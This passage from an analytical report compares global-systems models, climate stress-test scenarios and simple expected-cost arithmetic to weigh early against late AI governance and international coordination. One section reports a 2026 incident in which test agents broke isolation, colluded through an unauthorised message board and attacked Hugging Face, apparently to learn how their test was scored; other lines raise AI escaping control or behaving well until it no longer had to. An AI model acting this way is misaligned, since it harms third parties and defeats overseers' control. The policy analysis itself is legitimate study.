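Climate researchers later developed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of how societies could change by 2100. One of them, Regional Rivalry, shows that a global study can represent a divided world. In *The roads ahead* (2017), O'Neill and colleagues described a pathway in which nationalism revives, countries put their own security first, and international institutions weaken. Rogelj and colleagues reported in 2018 that no modelling team had found a way to limit warming to about 1.5°C under Regional Rivalry.

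The pathways contain no new climate policies. Researchers add these from separate "shared policy assumptions", which specify the goals, the rules and the obstacles to carrying them out. This keeps the policy separate from the background they test it against. Researchers can also use the assumptions to set different dates for regions to join an agreement, as in climate scenarios of early and late action.

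Planners could copy this design for AI. They might keep the background of Regional Rivalry and add a policy assumption in which the United States and its allies accept a limit on AI-run research in 2029, China accepts it in 2032 and all other countries accept it in 2036 (illustrative dates). Changing the dates would show the effect of each delay. But the analyst still makes all the choices. China joins in 2032 because the analyst chose that date, not because its government saw an advantage in waiting. If the United States offered China access to advanced chips in return for joining earlier, the date would stay the same unless the analyst changed it.

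### The technosphere projections: governance as a type of society

A civilisation's technosphere is all of its technological infrastructure and output. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) imagined how Earth's might look in 1,000 years, to give astronomers a wider range of ideas about what to look for around other stars. They used general morphological analysis, with 16 combinations of economic, political and social factors and 360 of technological factors, or 5,760 altogether. They removed inconsistent pairs, checked the remaining political and technological worlds against each other, and merged similar ones until ten scenarios were left.

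The political factor can be rule by one, by few, by all or by none. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assign these values to the world as a whole and add regional differences only when they fill in the details of each scenario. They class the present world as rule by few. This category is too broad for questions about coordination, because the United States and China would count as "few" whether they had signed a treaty or were racing each other.

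The consistency check also tied politics to economics. In the surviving scenarios, resources are always scarce under rule by one or a few and always abundant under rule by all. No scenario with rule by none survived. A reader therefore can't compare two forms of government in otherwise similar worlds.

Advanced technology plays an especially large part in three of the scenarios. In "Ouroboros", oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe. In "Deus Ex Machina", sentient AI systems depart to build across the solar system, and the technology they leave behind ends scarcity on Earth. In "Out of Eden", opponents of technology restore the Earth while its supporters expand into space using autonomous machines.

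*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) turns the ten scenarios into a simulation. Each year a society's technology grows and its resources shrink. The society collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology, lies dormant for some years, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

Blanco and colleagues represent governance through their assumptions about collapse and recovery. They chose the ranges for these assumptions to be consistent with one another, and they state that the values do not come from empirical observation.

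| Type of rule | Technology that survives a collapse | Years dormant | Resources restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| By one | 50–70% | 40–60 | 10–20% |
| By few | 20–60% | 50–100 | 10–35% |
| By all | 30–100% | 0–70 | 20–100% |

In Ouroboros, for example, society starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it runs out after about 615 years. It lies dormant for 70 years, then restarts with 280 units, 35 percent of the original amount. These last about 215 years, and it collapses again around year 900. By this arithmetic, the society is active for about 86 percent of the simulation's 1,000 years, close to the 87 percent average that Blanco and colleagues found over 200 runs with slightly varied numbers.

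The type of rule explains little of the results. Deus Ex Machina has rule by all, but its resource figures are close to those of Ouroboros, and its society is active for a similar share of the time, 91 percent. Restoration also has rule by all, but its society starts with half the resources of Ouroboros, uses them faster, and is active for only 57 percent of the time. Blanco and colleagues found that in most scenarios the outcome depends chiefly on how fast a society uses its resources and how much it recovers after a collapse. The share of technology that survives has almost no effect.

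Nobody in the simulation makes choices, and there are no rivals who could defect. The simulation also can't represent a delay in governance, because each society keeps the same type of rule for all 1,000 years. The danger from misaligned AI is part of a fixed annual chance of disaster, which in the most dangerous scenario is 0.5 percent, or about 39 percent over a century of activity. Blanco and colleagues suggest that AI safety research could lower this rate, and they test lower rates, but each stays constant throughout the simulation. Ouroboros has a rate of zero, even though its storyline includes an AI catastrophe.

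Blanco and colleagues suggest from these results that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as reducing existential hazards. That conclusion shouldn't guide AI policy, because every collapsed society restarts under the simulation's rules, and society would not recover if AI systems permanently took control or killed everyone.

### The co-evolutionary model: too little and too much governance

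Somyajit Chakraborty's *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* simulates how human wellbeing, AI development, governance and conflict affect one another. In the model, humans and AI systems benefit each other, and governance restrains conflict. Chakraborty scores each run with a "coexistence index", which is high when wellbeing, AI development and governance are all high and conflict stays under control. A separate index measures how far AI dominates people and institutions.

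| Run | Coexistence | AI domination | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Too much governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Too much governance gets a low coexistence score partly because strict governance holds back AI development, which Chakraborty's index counts as a loss. A government that cared only about preventing domination would rate the strict run as highly as the baseline. It would still have reason to worry about conflict and shocks to governance, since recovery took 85 time units under strict governance and at most 7.4 in the baseline.

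Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 starting points, with different initial levels of AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI, and 7 percent to a state in which neither side benefits much. The initial level of AI development mattered most. When it was low or moderate, the world usually reached coexistence even if governance started weak, but when it was high, AI came to dominate.

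This suggests that waiting is dangerous, since AI will have developed further by the time governance begins. But Chakraborty did not run a case in which governance arrives partway through, and the model's time units don't correspond to years. Legislators therefore can't use it to judge whether starting in 2028 would be soon enough. The percentages depend on which starting points Chakraborty included, so they aren't probabilities.

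No company or state makes decisions in this model, so none can defect. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the theory, not measurements of real societies, and acknowledges that the model omits much strategic behaviour. Chakraborty leaves for future work a version in which public institutions, firms and civil groups jointly determine the level of governance. That version would be far more useful for studying rivalry.

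### GATE: one planner for the world economy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025) to simulate how AI could automate work and change economic growth. It is an integrated assessment model, which means that it joins models from different fields, in this case AI engineering and economics. It works as a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms).
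2. More effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks that people do, and perform them in greater volume.
3. Automation raises economic output.
4. Part of the extra output goes into further investment in AI.

Unlike World3, GATE includes a decision-maker, a benevolent planner who makes all the world's saving and investment decisions to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time. Epoch AI chose this design because it kept the calculations manageable and avoided arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work.

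GATE lets users add policies such as a cap on large training runs or a tax on computer hardware, and see how much they slow automation. But the results would mislead anyone who used them to compare early with late governance. The model's planner already chooses the best path for consumption, and the model contains no AI catastrophe that a cap could prevent. So a cap can never improve the outcome, and an early cap worsens it at least as much as an equally strict late one. GATE can help estimate the economic losses from a policy, but someone would have to estimate the benefits separately.

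The model has a single planner, so no rival can defect. Epoch AI lists this among the model's main limitations, acknowledging that assuming coordinated investment may misrepresent the pace of AI progress and that the model can't show why competing firms might release a capability early or hold it back. An optional setting makes the planner short-sighted, so it ignores some of the benefits of research to society and invests too little in it. Such underinvestment is a real market failure, but it is close to the opposite of the one people worry about in an AI race, where fear of falling behind drives developers to move too fast.

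### What these models do well

Modelling the world as one system is easiest to justify over long periods. A role-playing game can follow ministers and executives through a months-long crisis, but nobody can predict who will hold those posts in 2090 or what they will want. Slow changes in population, energy supply or the stock of computer chips are easier to project. They can also determine whether a policy works, as World3's delayed run illustrates.

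Formal models are also useful for tracking feedbacks, because people are bad at following several at once. Few readers could work out unaided how a cap on training would affect automation, then output, then the money available for further investment. Meadows and colleagues argued that a formal model helps here because anyone can inspect its assumptions and a computer can trace their consequences without error.

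Modelling the whole world also exposes inconsistencies in a scenario. A narrative about five AI companies might give each one a quarter of the world's advanced chips, which is plausible for any single company but adds up to 125% of the supply. A global model with a limited supply of chips would not allow this.

GATE's all-powerful planner shows roughly what a fully coordinated world could achieve, at least in terms of consumption. An analyst could compare this result with a model of competing firms to estimate how much coordination is worth. However, the planner's choices are not a prediction of what companies and governments will do.

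### Who slows the world down?

A global-systems study can find that the world does better if it slows AI development, but no single actor can make laws for the whole world or controls all its data centres. To turn the finding into a policy, someone has to specify which companies would stop which training runs, who would inspect them, and what would happen to a country that refused.

The earlier example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two blocs each own half of the computing capacity, and rules come into force after two years, but only one bloc obeys them. Its capacity then grows by 20 percent a year, while its rival's continues to grow by 50 percent. After six years the first bloc has 233 units and the second has 570, for a total of 803. If both blocs had instead adopted the rules two years later, the total would have been 729. In this example, governance restrains capacity more when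 both blocs obey it, even if it starts two years later.

A one-system model could reproduce the total of 803 by assuming weaker rules, but it would miss the difference between the blocs. The bloc that followed the rules now has less than half of its rival's capacity, which gives it a strong reason to abandon them. Race models start from such incentives, which a single global parameter does not represent.

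World totals are also less informative about AI than about the climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from, so the total matters most. A dangerous AI capability first appears in one place, and the leading developer may reach it even if the world's average progress is slow. In the example, the largest bloc has 570 units when only one side obeys the early rules, but 365 when both adopt them late. A planner who watched only the total would underestimate how much further ahead the leader is in the first case.

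Donges and colleagues reject the idea that technology as a whole is beyond human control, citing the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and Germany's exit from nuclear power. They also argue that societies' ability to steer technology emerges from networks of individuals, not from some independent will. This is the right reply to fatalism, but both examples also count against leaving governments out of a model, because particular governments negotiated the CFC ban and closed the German reactors. A model without governments can't explain why they succeeded or help us judge whether others could do the same with AI.

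A planner can get the most from both kinds of study by using a global model to find out how much restraint is needed and by when, and then an actor-based scenario to test whether companies and states would supply it. They differ in the following ways:

| | Global-systems analysis | Actor-based scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The analyst or a single planner | Each company and state separately |
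| How governance enters | As a parameter or storyline for the world | As laws, offers and agreements that particular actors make |
| Why governance comes late | The analyst sets a later date | Actors stall, disagree or wait for a warning event (a visible accident or misuse) |
| What a rival can do | Usually nothing; at most, join on a date the analyst sets | Comply, cheat, retaliate or try to overtake |
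| Useful time span | Decades or centuries | Months to a decade or two |
| Best use | Finding slow feedbacks and the cost of delay | Finding who must move first and where an agreement could fail |
| Main weakness | Nobody carries out the policy | The results depend on how writers or players think the actors would behave |

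## Setting the timing: early against late governance

To estimate the harm from delay, a planner needs two scenarios that differ in when binding rules take effect and in as little else as possible. If the early scenario also has friendlier governments or safer AI, the planner can't tell how much of its better outcome came from acting early. Central banks have built such pairs for climate policy, but even these often differ in more than timing.

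### Building a fair pair

The planner first names the capability whose arrival separates early governance from late, and defines it in terms an inspector could test. In this invented example, the capability is AI that can run a whole research laboratory unaided. Both scenarios use the same arrival date, which is the date the capability would first exist inside any company if there were no rules. The planner also distinguishes the date a legislature passes the rules from the date inspectors can enforce them.

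| | Early scenario | Late scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first exists | January 2031 | January 2031 |
| Legislature passes the rules | January 2028 | January 2032 |
| Time until enforcement | 24 months | 24 months |
| Rules bind | January 2030, a year before the capability | January 2034, three years after it |
| Content of the rules, number of developers, behaviour of rivals | Same | Same |

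If enforcement took 40 months to begin instead of 24, the "early" law would bind in May 2031, four months too late. Inspectors would also face more capable AI after the wait. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 64-fold over 24 months.

The comparison should include differences between the scenarios that result from the delay. Legislators in 2032 would know more about the danger than legislators in 2028, and companies would have built more data centres. Waiting doesn't itself improve relations between Washington and Beijing, so those relations should be the same in both scenarios. A planner can run the late scenario twice, once with the early scenario's rules and once with rules that legislators have improved using what they learned. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much the learning helped.

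Both scenarios should also end on the same date, and late enough for slow harms to appear.

### The Bank of England's climate scenarios

In 2021 the Bank of England asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate their losses under three climate scenarios, each running from 2021 to 2050. The Bank's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) set out the policies in the scenarios and their dates.

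| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy begins | 2021 | 2031 | Never |
| Carbon price per tonne | Rises from about $30 to just under $900 in 2050 | Stays at $30 until 2030, then climbs to over $1,000 in 2050 | Does not rise |
| Warming by the end of the scenario | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Economy | Little overall effect on growth | Sharp recession | Permanently lower growth |

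According to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), banks projected climate-related credit losses 30 percent higher in the Late Action scenario than in the Early Action scenario. Late Action added about £110 billion to their normal losses, which is the cost of the whole late transition, not just the delay. If the 30 percent refers to the same losses, the early transition would cost banks about £85 billion, and the ten-year delay would add about £25 billion.

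When several banks assessed the same corporate customers, the most cautious loss estimates were on average about ten times the least cautious. Yet the Bank of England found that every participant expected lower losses from early action than from late action. The ranking of early action over late action is therefore much better supported than the £25 billion figure.

In the third scenario, with no additional action, banks projected loan losses just over 50 percent above normal, whereas in Late Action the rate more than doubled. Judged by bank lending alone, doing nothing looks better than acting late, because the exercise covers only 30 years. That period includes only some of the harm from warming, but the costs of a late transition are concentrated within it. Insurers, who pay for floods and storms, did worst with no additional action, and so did the financial sector as a whole. Green Alliance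 (2022), an environmental think tank citing the Bank's results, put the combined losses of banks and insurers in that scenario at £334 billion by 2050. An AI study that counted only the revenue companies lost before 2035 would probably make inaction look better for the same reason.

The Bank's early and late scenarios are nearly a fair comparison, since both reach net zero around 2050 with the same peak warming. But the Bank assumed equal warming for simplicity. It acknowledged that early action has the best chance of limiting climate change, and that governments that start late have less time to correct policies that don't work. The 30 percent is therefore the cost of a delay in which late policies still hold warming to the same peak.

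The Bank also told participants to assume their balance sheets stayed as they were at the end of 2020. Real banks would have ten years to reduce their lending to oil companies before the late transition, so this assumption may exaggerate losses in the late scenario more than in the early one.

### The central banks' network and its mixed pairs

The Bank adapted its scenarios from those of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors. The NGFS (2024) calls a transition orderly if governments introduce climate policies early and tighten them gradually. It calls a transition disorderly if policies come late or differ between countries and sectors. The second definition groups delay with poor coordination, but a study of AI governance needs to treat the two separately.

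The network's main long-term pair of scenarios has a different problem, because the late scenario has an easier target as well as a later start. In Net Zero 2050, governments adopt ambitious policies immediately, as of 2025, and aim for 1.5°C (Hayez, Lécuyer and colleagues, 2025, *NGFS long-term scenarios, narratives and key findings*). In Delayed Transition, annual emissions don't fall until 2030, and governments then aim to stay below 2°C. The difference in cost between the two scenarios therefore isn't the cost of delay alone.

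The NGFS's *The near-term impacts of climate policies and climate change* (2025) compares two scenarios to 2030: "Highway to Paris", an orderly transition, and "Sudden Wake-Up Call", in which governments start three years later and act abruptly in 2027. World output in 2030 is 0.4 percent below the baseline in Highway to Paris and 1.3 percent below it in Sudden Wake-Up Call. The loss is more than three times as large in the delayed scenario, but some of the 0.9-point gap must come from other differences in policy. BBVA Research (2025), the research arm of a Spanish bank, notes that governments in Highway to Paris coordinate globally and spend 80 percent of their carbon-tax revenue on green research, while those in Sudden Wake-Up Call impose steep and uncoordinated carbon prices. To separate the effects of timing and coordination, the NGFS could add a scenario in which carbon prices rise early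 but each country sets its own.

The Fragmented World scenario assumes a late and uncoordinated policy response. Countries with net-zero targets get 80 percent of the way to them, and the rest continue with current policies.

An early scenario also goes out of date. Hayez and colleagues report that Net Zero 2050 became less orderly with each edition from 2020 to 2024, because emissions stayed high and the same target then required sharper cuts. They now describe it as "as orderly as still possible". NGFS (2024) estimates that the carbon price needed in 2035 rose by about $50 a tonne between the last two editions, to around $300. An AI scenario that assumes a treaty in 2027 will need a similar revision if 2027 passes without one.

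The network's estimates of damage from warming proved less reliable than its policy dates. In 2024 it adopted a new formula for converting climate change into economic loss, and its projected losses in 2050 rose from 2–5 percent of world output to 7–15 percent. The paper behind the formula was retracted on December 3, 2025. Critics had found that the results were sensitive to including one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors (NGFS, 2025). The short-term figures don't depend on that paper.

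### What does not carry over to AI

A government that starts governing AI late will not know how late it is. Nobody knows when AI will be able to run a research laboratory, and a company that builds such a system may keep it secret. Climate policy is easier to time because warming depends on emissions that scientists can measure, so a government starting in 2031 can work out roughly how fast it must cut them.

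The Bank could also assume that the late transition succeeds. AI planners can justify this assumption least of all, because governments may be unable to impose the rules once a system escapes human control. A late AI scenario that reaches the same safe outcome as the early one leaves out the main reason to act early.

Governments could learn more by waiting to govern AI than by waiting to act on climate change, which is one argument for delay. They already know that burning coal warms the planet, and another ten years of observation would change climate policy only modestly. Ten more years of experience with AI could change their view of which systems are dangerous and how to prevent the harm.

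### The case for acting early

The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that regulators are too slow for the technology. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass. At the rates the Centre cites, the effective compute available to AI developers would grow by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, or roughly 1,700 to 3,400 over three years. Legislators who begin drafting after a danger appears will be writing about systems that developers have long since replaced, although effective compute doesn't measure danger itself.

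Regulators may also lose leverage over the companies they regulate. The Centre says large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic, and expects AI companies to use the threat more. A government whose hospitals and tax office run on one company's AI would struggle to resist such a threat.

Some harms are also irreversible. Catastrophes are the obvious cases, but *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a milder example. Once schools have built their teaching around language models, removing the models may be impossible even if they turn out to harm learning.

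Many governments resist early rules because they fear losing a race, but Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the lead they would gain doesn't last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules for a few months' advantage could therefore lose the advantage and still lack the rules. Abiri also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he cites for this concerns environmental regulation, however, and it is less clear that a strict limit on AI-run research would have the same effect. The shrinking gap can also be an argument against early rules, because if rivals are only months behind, a country that slows down alone will soon lose its lead.

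### The case for waiting

David Collingridge described the basic difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of early action stress how hard change becomes, while those who prefer to wait stress how little governments know at the start. Collingridge recommended choosing policies that are easy to correct.

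Rules written before regulators understand AI may restrict the wrong thing. Although the Centre for Future Generations sees AI governance as urgent, it thinks the AI Act may be premature and may commit European institutions to an approach that doesn't suit how AI develops. Winter and Bullock make a related criticism of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible catastrophe before the science is certain. They argue that the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate because it assumes nobody understands the risk. They add that strict rules may drive developers to countries with less oversight.

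Waiting to regulate also preserves AI's benefits. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". If an AI system would have helped find a cure for a fatal disease, a rule that delays the system by two years will cause deaths, and the people who die will not know that the rule was responsible.

Advocates of early and late governance disagree mainly about whether warning signs will appear before the danger becomes unmanageable. If AI systems cause a series of small, instructive accidents, a government that waits will write better rules and lose little. But a sufficiently capable system might behave well until it no longer had to, in which case governments would have learned very little while they waited.

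### Building capacity first

Radical Optionality, Winter and Bullock's proposal to build regulatory capacity now and hold back heavier rules, is meant to escape this choice. It rests on five assumptions:

- Transformative AI could well arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Great uncertainty remains about how and when it will come, and how best to govern it.
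- Its military uses mean it will eventually need some governance.
- Institutions able to govern it take a long time to build.

The last assumption matters most. If a government could hire and train a competent inspectorate in two months, it would lose little by waiting.

Besides the reporting rules, whistleblower protections and model testing described at the start, Winter and Bullock want allied governments to share what they know about AI capabilities. They also want definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. They say these measures would place negligible burdens on companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is plausible for most of the measures, but they also consider making testing mandatory, and a company that must wait for an official test before a launch may not find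 the burden negligible. Tests before release would also miss a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Winter and Bullock propose regulating "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". Officials, companies and opposition parties may never agree that it has become clear. A legislature could reduce this problem by passing a law now whose limits take effect automatically once an AI system passes a named test. Such a law would count as early governance, but it would cost companies little until then.

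### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of learning

Acemoglu and Lensman built a mathematical model of how quickly a society should adopt a transformative technology when it might prove disastrous. In the model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some can't switch back.

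As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none is coming. In the numerical example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20 percent, and if there is one, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under the model's updating formula, 20 quiet years lower that chance to about 8 percent, and 40 lower it to about 3 percent.

A planner acting for society moves a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. With the values in the example, the condition is:

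N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − h)]

N and O are what the sector would produce with the new and old technologies, which improve at rates h and g respectively. μ is the current belief that a disaster lies ahead, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike. η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, here 50 percent. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the planner's discount rate, 4 percent a year. The right-hand side multiplies the yearly risk of being trapped by everything the sector would then lose, which is the old technology's future output plus all the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

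The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent, the least dangerous sectors (δ = 1) switch after about 18 years under this condition. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent, the least dangerous sectors switch after about 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60. Faster progress delays the most dangerous uses because the potential damage also grows faster, and because the distant future becomes so valuable that a few years' delay matters little.

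In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that would be disastrous for a democracy. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but regulators may lack the information to set it. A single tax for all sectors slows adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars dangerous ones until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation if companies in every sector bear less than the full damage.

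In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, governments restrict the technology so that they can learn about it before it spreads, whereas advocates of waiting say that governments should learn before they restrict it. But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how widely it uses the technology. They acknowledge that if people discover dangers mainly through use, some early adoption would be worth the risk.

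The model also has only one planner and one economy, so no foreign state can adopt faster, pull ahead or cause a disaster that spreads across borders. In a world of rivals, a country that waited 40 years might suffer the damage anyway and miss the benefits. The new technology also improves at a fixed rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so the model is about deployment and can't show what a limit on AI research would achieve. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore not advice on when to lift such a limit.

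### A small calculation, with and without rivals

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, makes it easier to add rivals. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI danger is real (p = 0.1). If it is real and nobody acts, it does 100 units of harm (L = 100). Rules cost 3 units (C = 3). Early rules avert 60 percent of the harm, and late rules avert 20 percent. Governments adopt late rules only if the danger proves real.

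- **Early:** the government always pays 3. There is a 10 percent chance that 40 units of harm get through, so the expected cost is 3 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.
- **Late:** there is a 10 percent chance of paying 3 and suffering 80 units of harm, so the expected cost is 0.1 × (3 + 80) = 8.3.

With no rules at all, the expected cost is 10. In general, acting early is cheaper when

(1 − p)C < p × (difference in effectiveness) × L.

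The left side is the expected loss from rules that prove unnecessary, here 2.7. The right side is the extra harm that early rules are expected to prevent, here 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4. If the other values stay the same, early rules have a lower total expected loss than late ones when the chance of danger is above about 7 percent.

The result reverses if the late response is made more effective. It also reverses if rivals refuse to adopt the rules, which halves the effect of both early and late rules.

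| Assumption | Cost of early rules | Cost of late rules | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rules avert 60%, late rules 20% | 7.0 | 8.3 | Early |
| Late rules avert 40% instead | 7.0 | 6.3 | Late |
| Rivals stay out, so early rules avert 30% and late rules 10% | 10.0 | 9.3 | Late |

In the last row, early rules cost exactly as much as having no rules.

The second row helps to show what Radical Optionality could be worth. If a trained inspectorate is what raises the effectiveness of late rules from 20 to 40 percent, it would be worth up to 2 units compared with an unprepared late response. For late rules with an inspectorate to beat early rules as well, the inspectorate would have to cost less than 0.7 units. This comparison slightly understates the value of early rules, because a trained inspectorate would probably improve them too.

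Advocates of early action can reasonably reply to the last row that rivals may join because another country went first. A working law would give them a text to copy and evidence that the first country was serious. Suppose there is some chance that early rules draw rivals in and so regain their full 60 percent effect, while late rules never do. Early rules are then the better choice in this calculation if that chance is above about 23 percent. If a disaster were certain to bring rivals into a late agreement, the chance would have to be above about 57 percent. The calculation leaves out the possibility that early rules encourage a rival to speed up. The best timing therefore depends heavily on how rivals would respond, which cannot be determined from the climate scenarios or Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

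### Does early law fit? The AI Act's postponement

The EU's AI Act is the best available test of whether a law written early will suit the technology when its rules start to apply. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products.

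*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that a law delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk duties took effect on July 27, six days before the first of them were due to begin. It moved the two start dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The wait between the Act's entry into force and its first high-risk duties therefore grew from 24 months to 40. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

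This suggests that an early law may not take effect on the date it sets. It is weaker evidence that the rules were wrong, because the same duties could still work once the standards exist. We can also learn little from it about limits on the most capable AI, since the high-risk duties concern particular uses. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

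The amendment also weakens one argument for waiting. The Centre for Future Generations had expected the Act to be difficult to amend, but the EU amended it within about eight months of the Commission's proposal. The amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026. If legislators can correct an early law this quickly, passing one is less risky. But companies had good reason to support a delay, and they may resist an amendment that tightens limits on their most valuable systems.

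### Does a warning event bring binding rules? The Hugging Face incident

Many late-governance scenarios depend on a warning event. The Centre for Future Generations thinks meaningful international cooperation may become feasible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to act.

Such an event may have happened in July 2026. From July 11 to 13, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They had been taking a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation, published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the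 test was scored.

By October 7, twelve weeks after the attack, the response had included investigations and promises but apparently no new binding law. Axios reported in September that Senator Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on September 9, according to Reuters. It also paused some of its training, and at the end of September it joined other companies in signing a voluntary White House accord. On October 5 the New York City Council questioned witnesses from AI companies about the risks.

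Other legal developments from the same period were not responses to the attack. On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. By April, New York had already finalised the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models from January 2027. In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI bill on September 14, but the government's update a week earlier had listed no bill on frontier AI.

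Twelve weeks after the Hugging Face attack, it is too early to conclude that no law will follow. Congress took almost 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in March 1989. The Federal Trade Commission could also impose binding orders under existing laws. The attack did far less visible damage than an oil spill, so a worse incident might produce a stronger reaction. But the response so far is evidence against scenarios in which a serious warning leads to binding limits within weeks.

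A planner can add both experiences to the earlier calculation. When late rules avert 40 percent of the harm, waiting had an expected cost of 6.3, against 7 for early rules. If there is only an even chance that a real danger leads to any late rules, the expected cost of waiting rises to 8.15. Waiting would keep the lower expected cost only if late rules were at least 81 percent likely to follow. But early rules may be delayed too, as the AI Act's were. If there is an even chance that they bind only after the capability exists, and then avert 40 percent of the harm instead of 60, their expected cost rises to 8. The two policies then have nearly the same expected cost, and a small change in any of the invented numbers could give either one the lower cost.

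## Whether a single coordinated response is realistic

Early rules for transformative AI are much more useful if rivals adopt them too, and many proposals assume they will. There is little evidence that the world will coordinate on a single response in the next few years. A narrower agreement, in which the United States and China cap the largest training runs and press other countries to do the same, looks technically possible. But neither government has shown that it wants one, and compliance will become harder to check as smaller training runs produce more powerful models.

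### What the assumption contains

A coordinated response depends on six things, and a planner can look for evidence of each one separately.

| Part | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Shared belief in the danger | Does every party that could wreck the agreement think the danger justifies a sacrifice? |
| Few enough parties | How many companies or states have to agree before the limit protects anyone? |
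| Verification | Can each party find out in time whether the others comply? |
| Enforcement | What happens to a violator, and who makes it happen? |
| Benefits for those who hold back | Is a party better off inside the agreement than outside it? |
| Durability | Would the agreement survive a new government, a technical breakthrough or a war? |

If each of the six parts had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the whole would have only a 26 percent chance. They aren't independent, because leaders who were frightened enough would accept more intrusive inspections and harsher penalties. Evidence about what leaders believe therefore probably matters most.

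### Four kinds of coordination

People use "coordination" for arrangements that differ greatly in who has to agree.

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | Closest example | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world authority | Every major power, which hands over control of advanced AI | The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946 | Enforcement against a great power |
| Treaty among states | Most states, on the same rules | The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Making it costlier to stay out than to join |
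| US–China deal that others join | Two governments, which then press the rest | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which grew out of American and Soviet drafts | Verification between rivals |
| Matched company commitments | A handful of executives | Pledges in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators | Enforcement, and companies in other countries |

If six American companies keep a promise to one another, that is little evidence of whether China would keep a treaty. The success of a treaty on refrigerants is also little evidence of whether a great power would let foreigners run its AI laboratories.

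In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager compare three international regimes, each demanding more of states than the last. Under a non-proliferation regime, the leading states keep their own programmes, stop the technology from spreading and agree on norms for its use. A verification regime requires states to share sensitive information so that they can check what the others are doing. An international monopoly requires them to give up their separate programmes and leave advanced development to one shared body.

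Emery-Xu and his colleagues conclude that only non-proliferation combined with norms of use has a strong precedent among powerful military technologies. Unfortunately, this regime does the least about the countries most likely to reach a dangerous AI capability first. The precedent offers some reassurance that models can be kept from terrorists, but addressing a race between the United States and China would require at least verification, which has less precedent.

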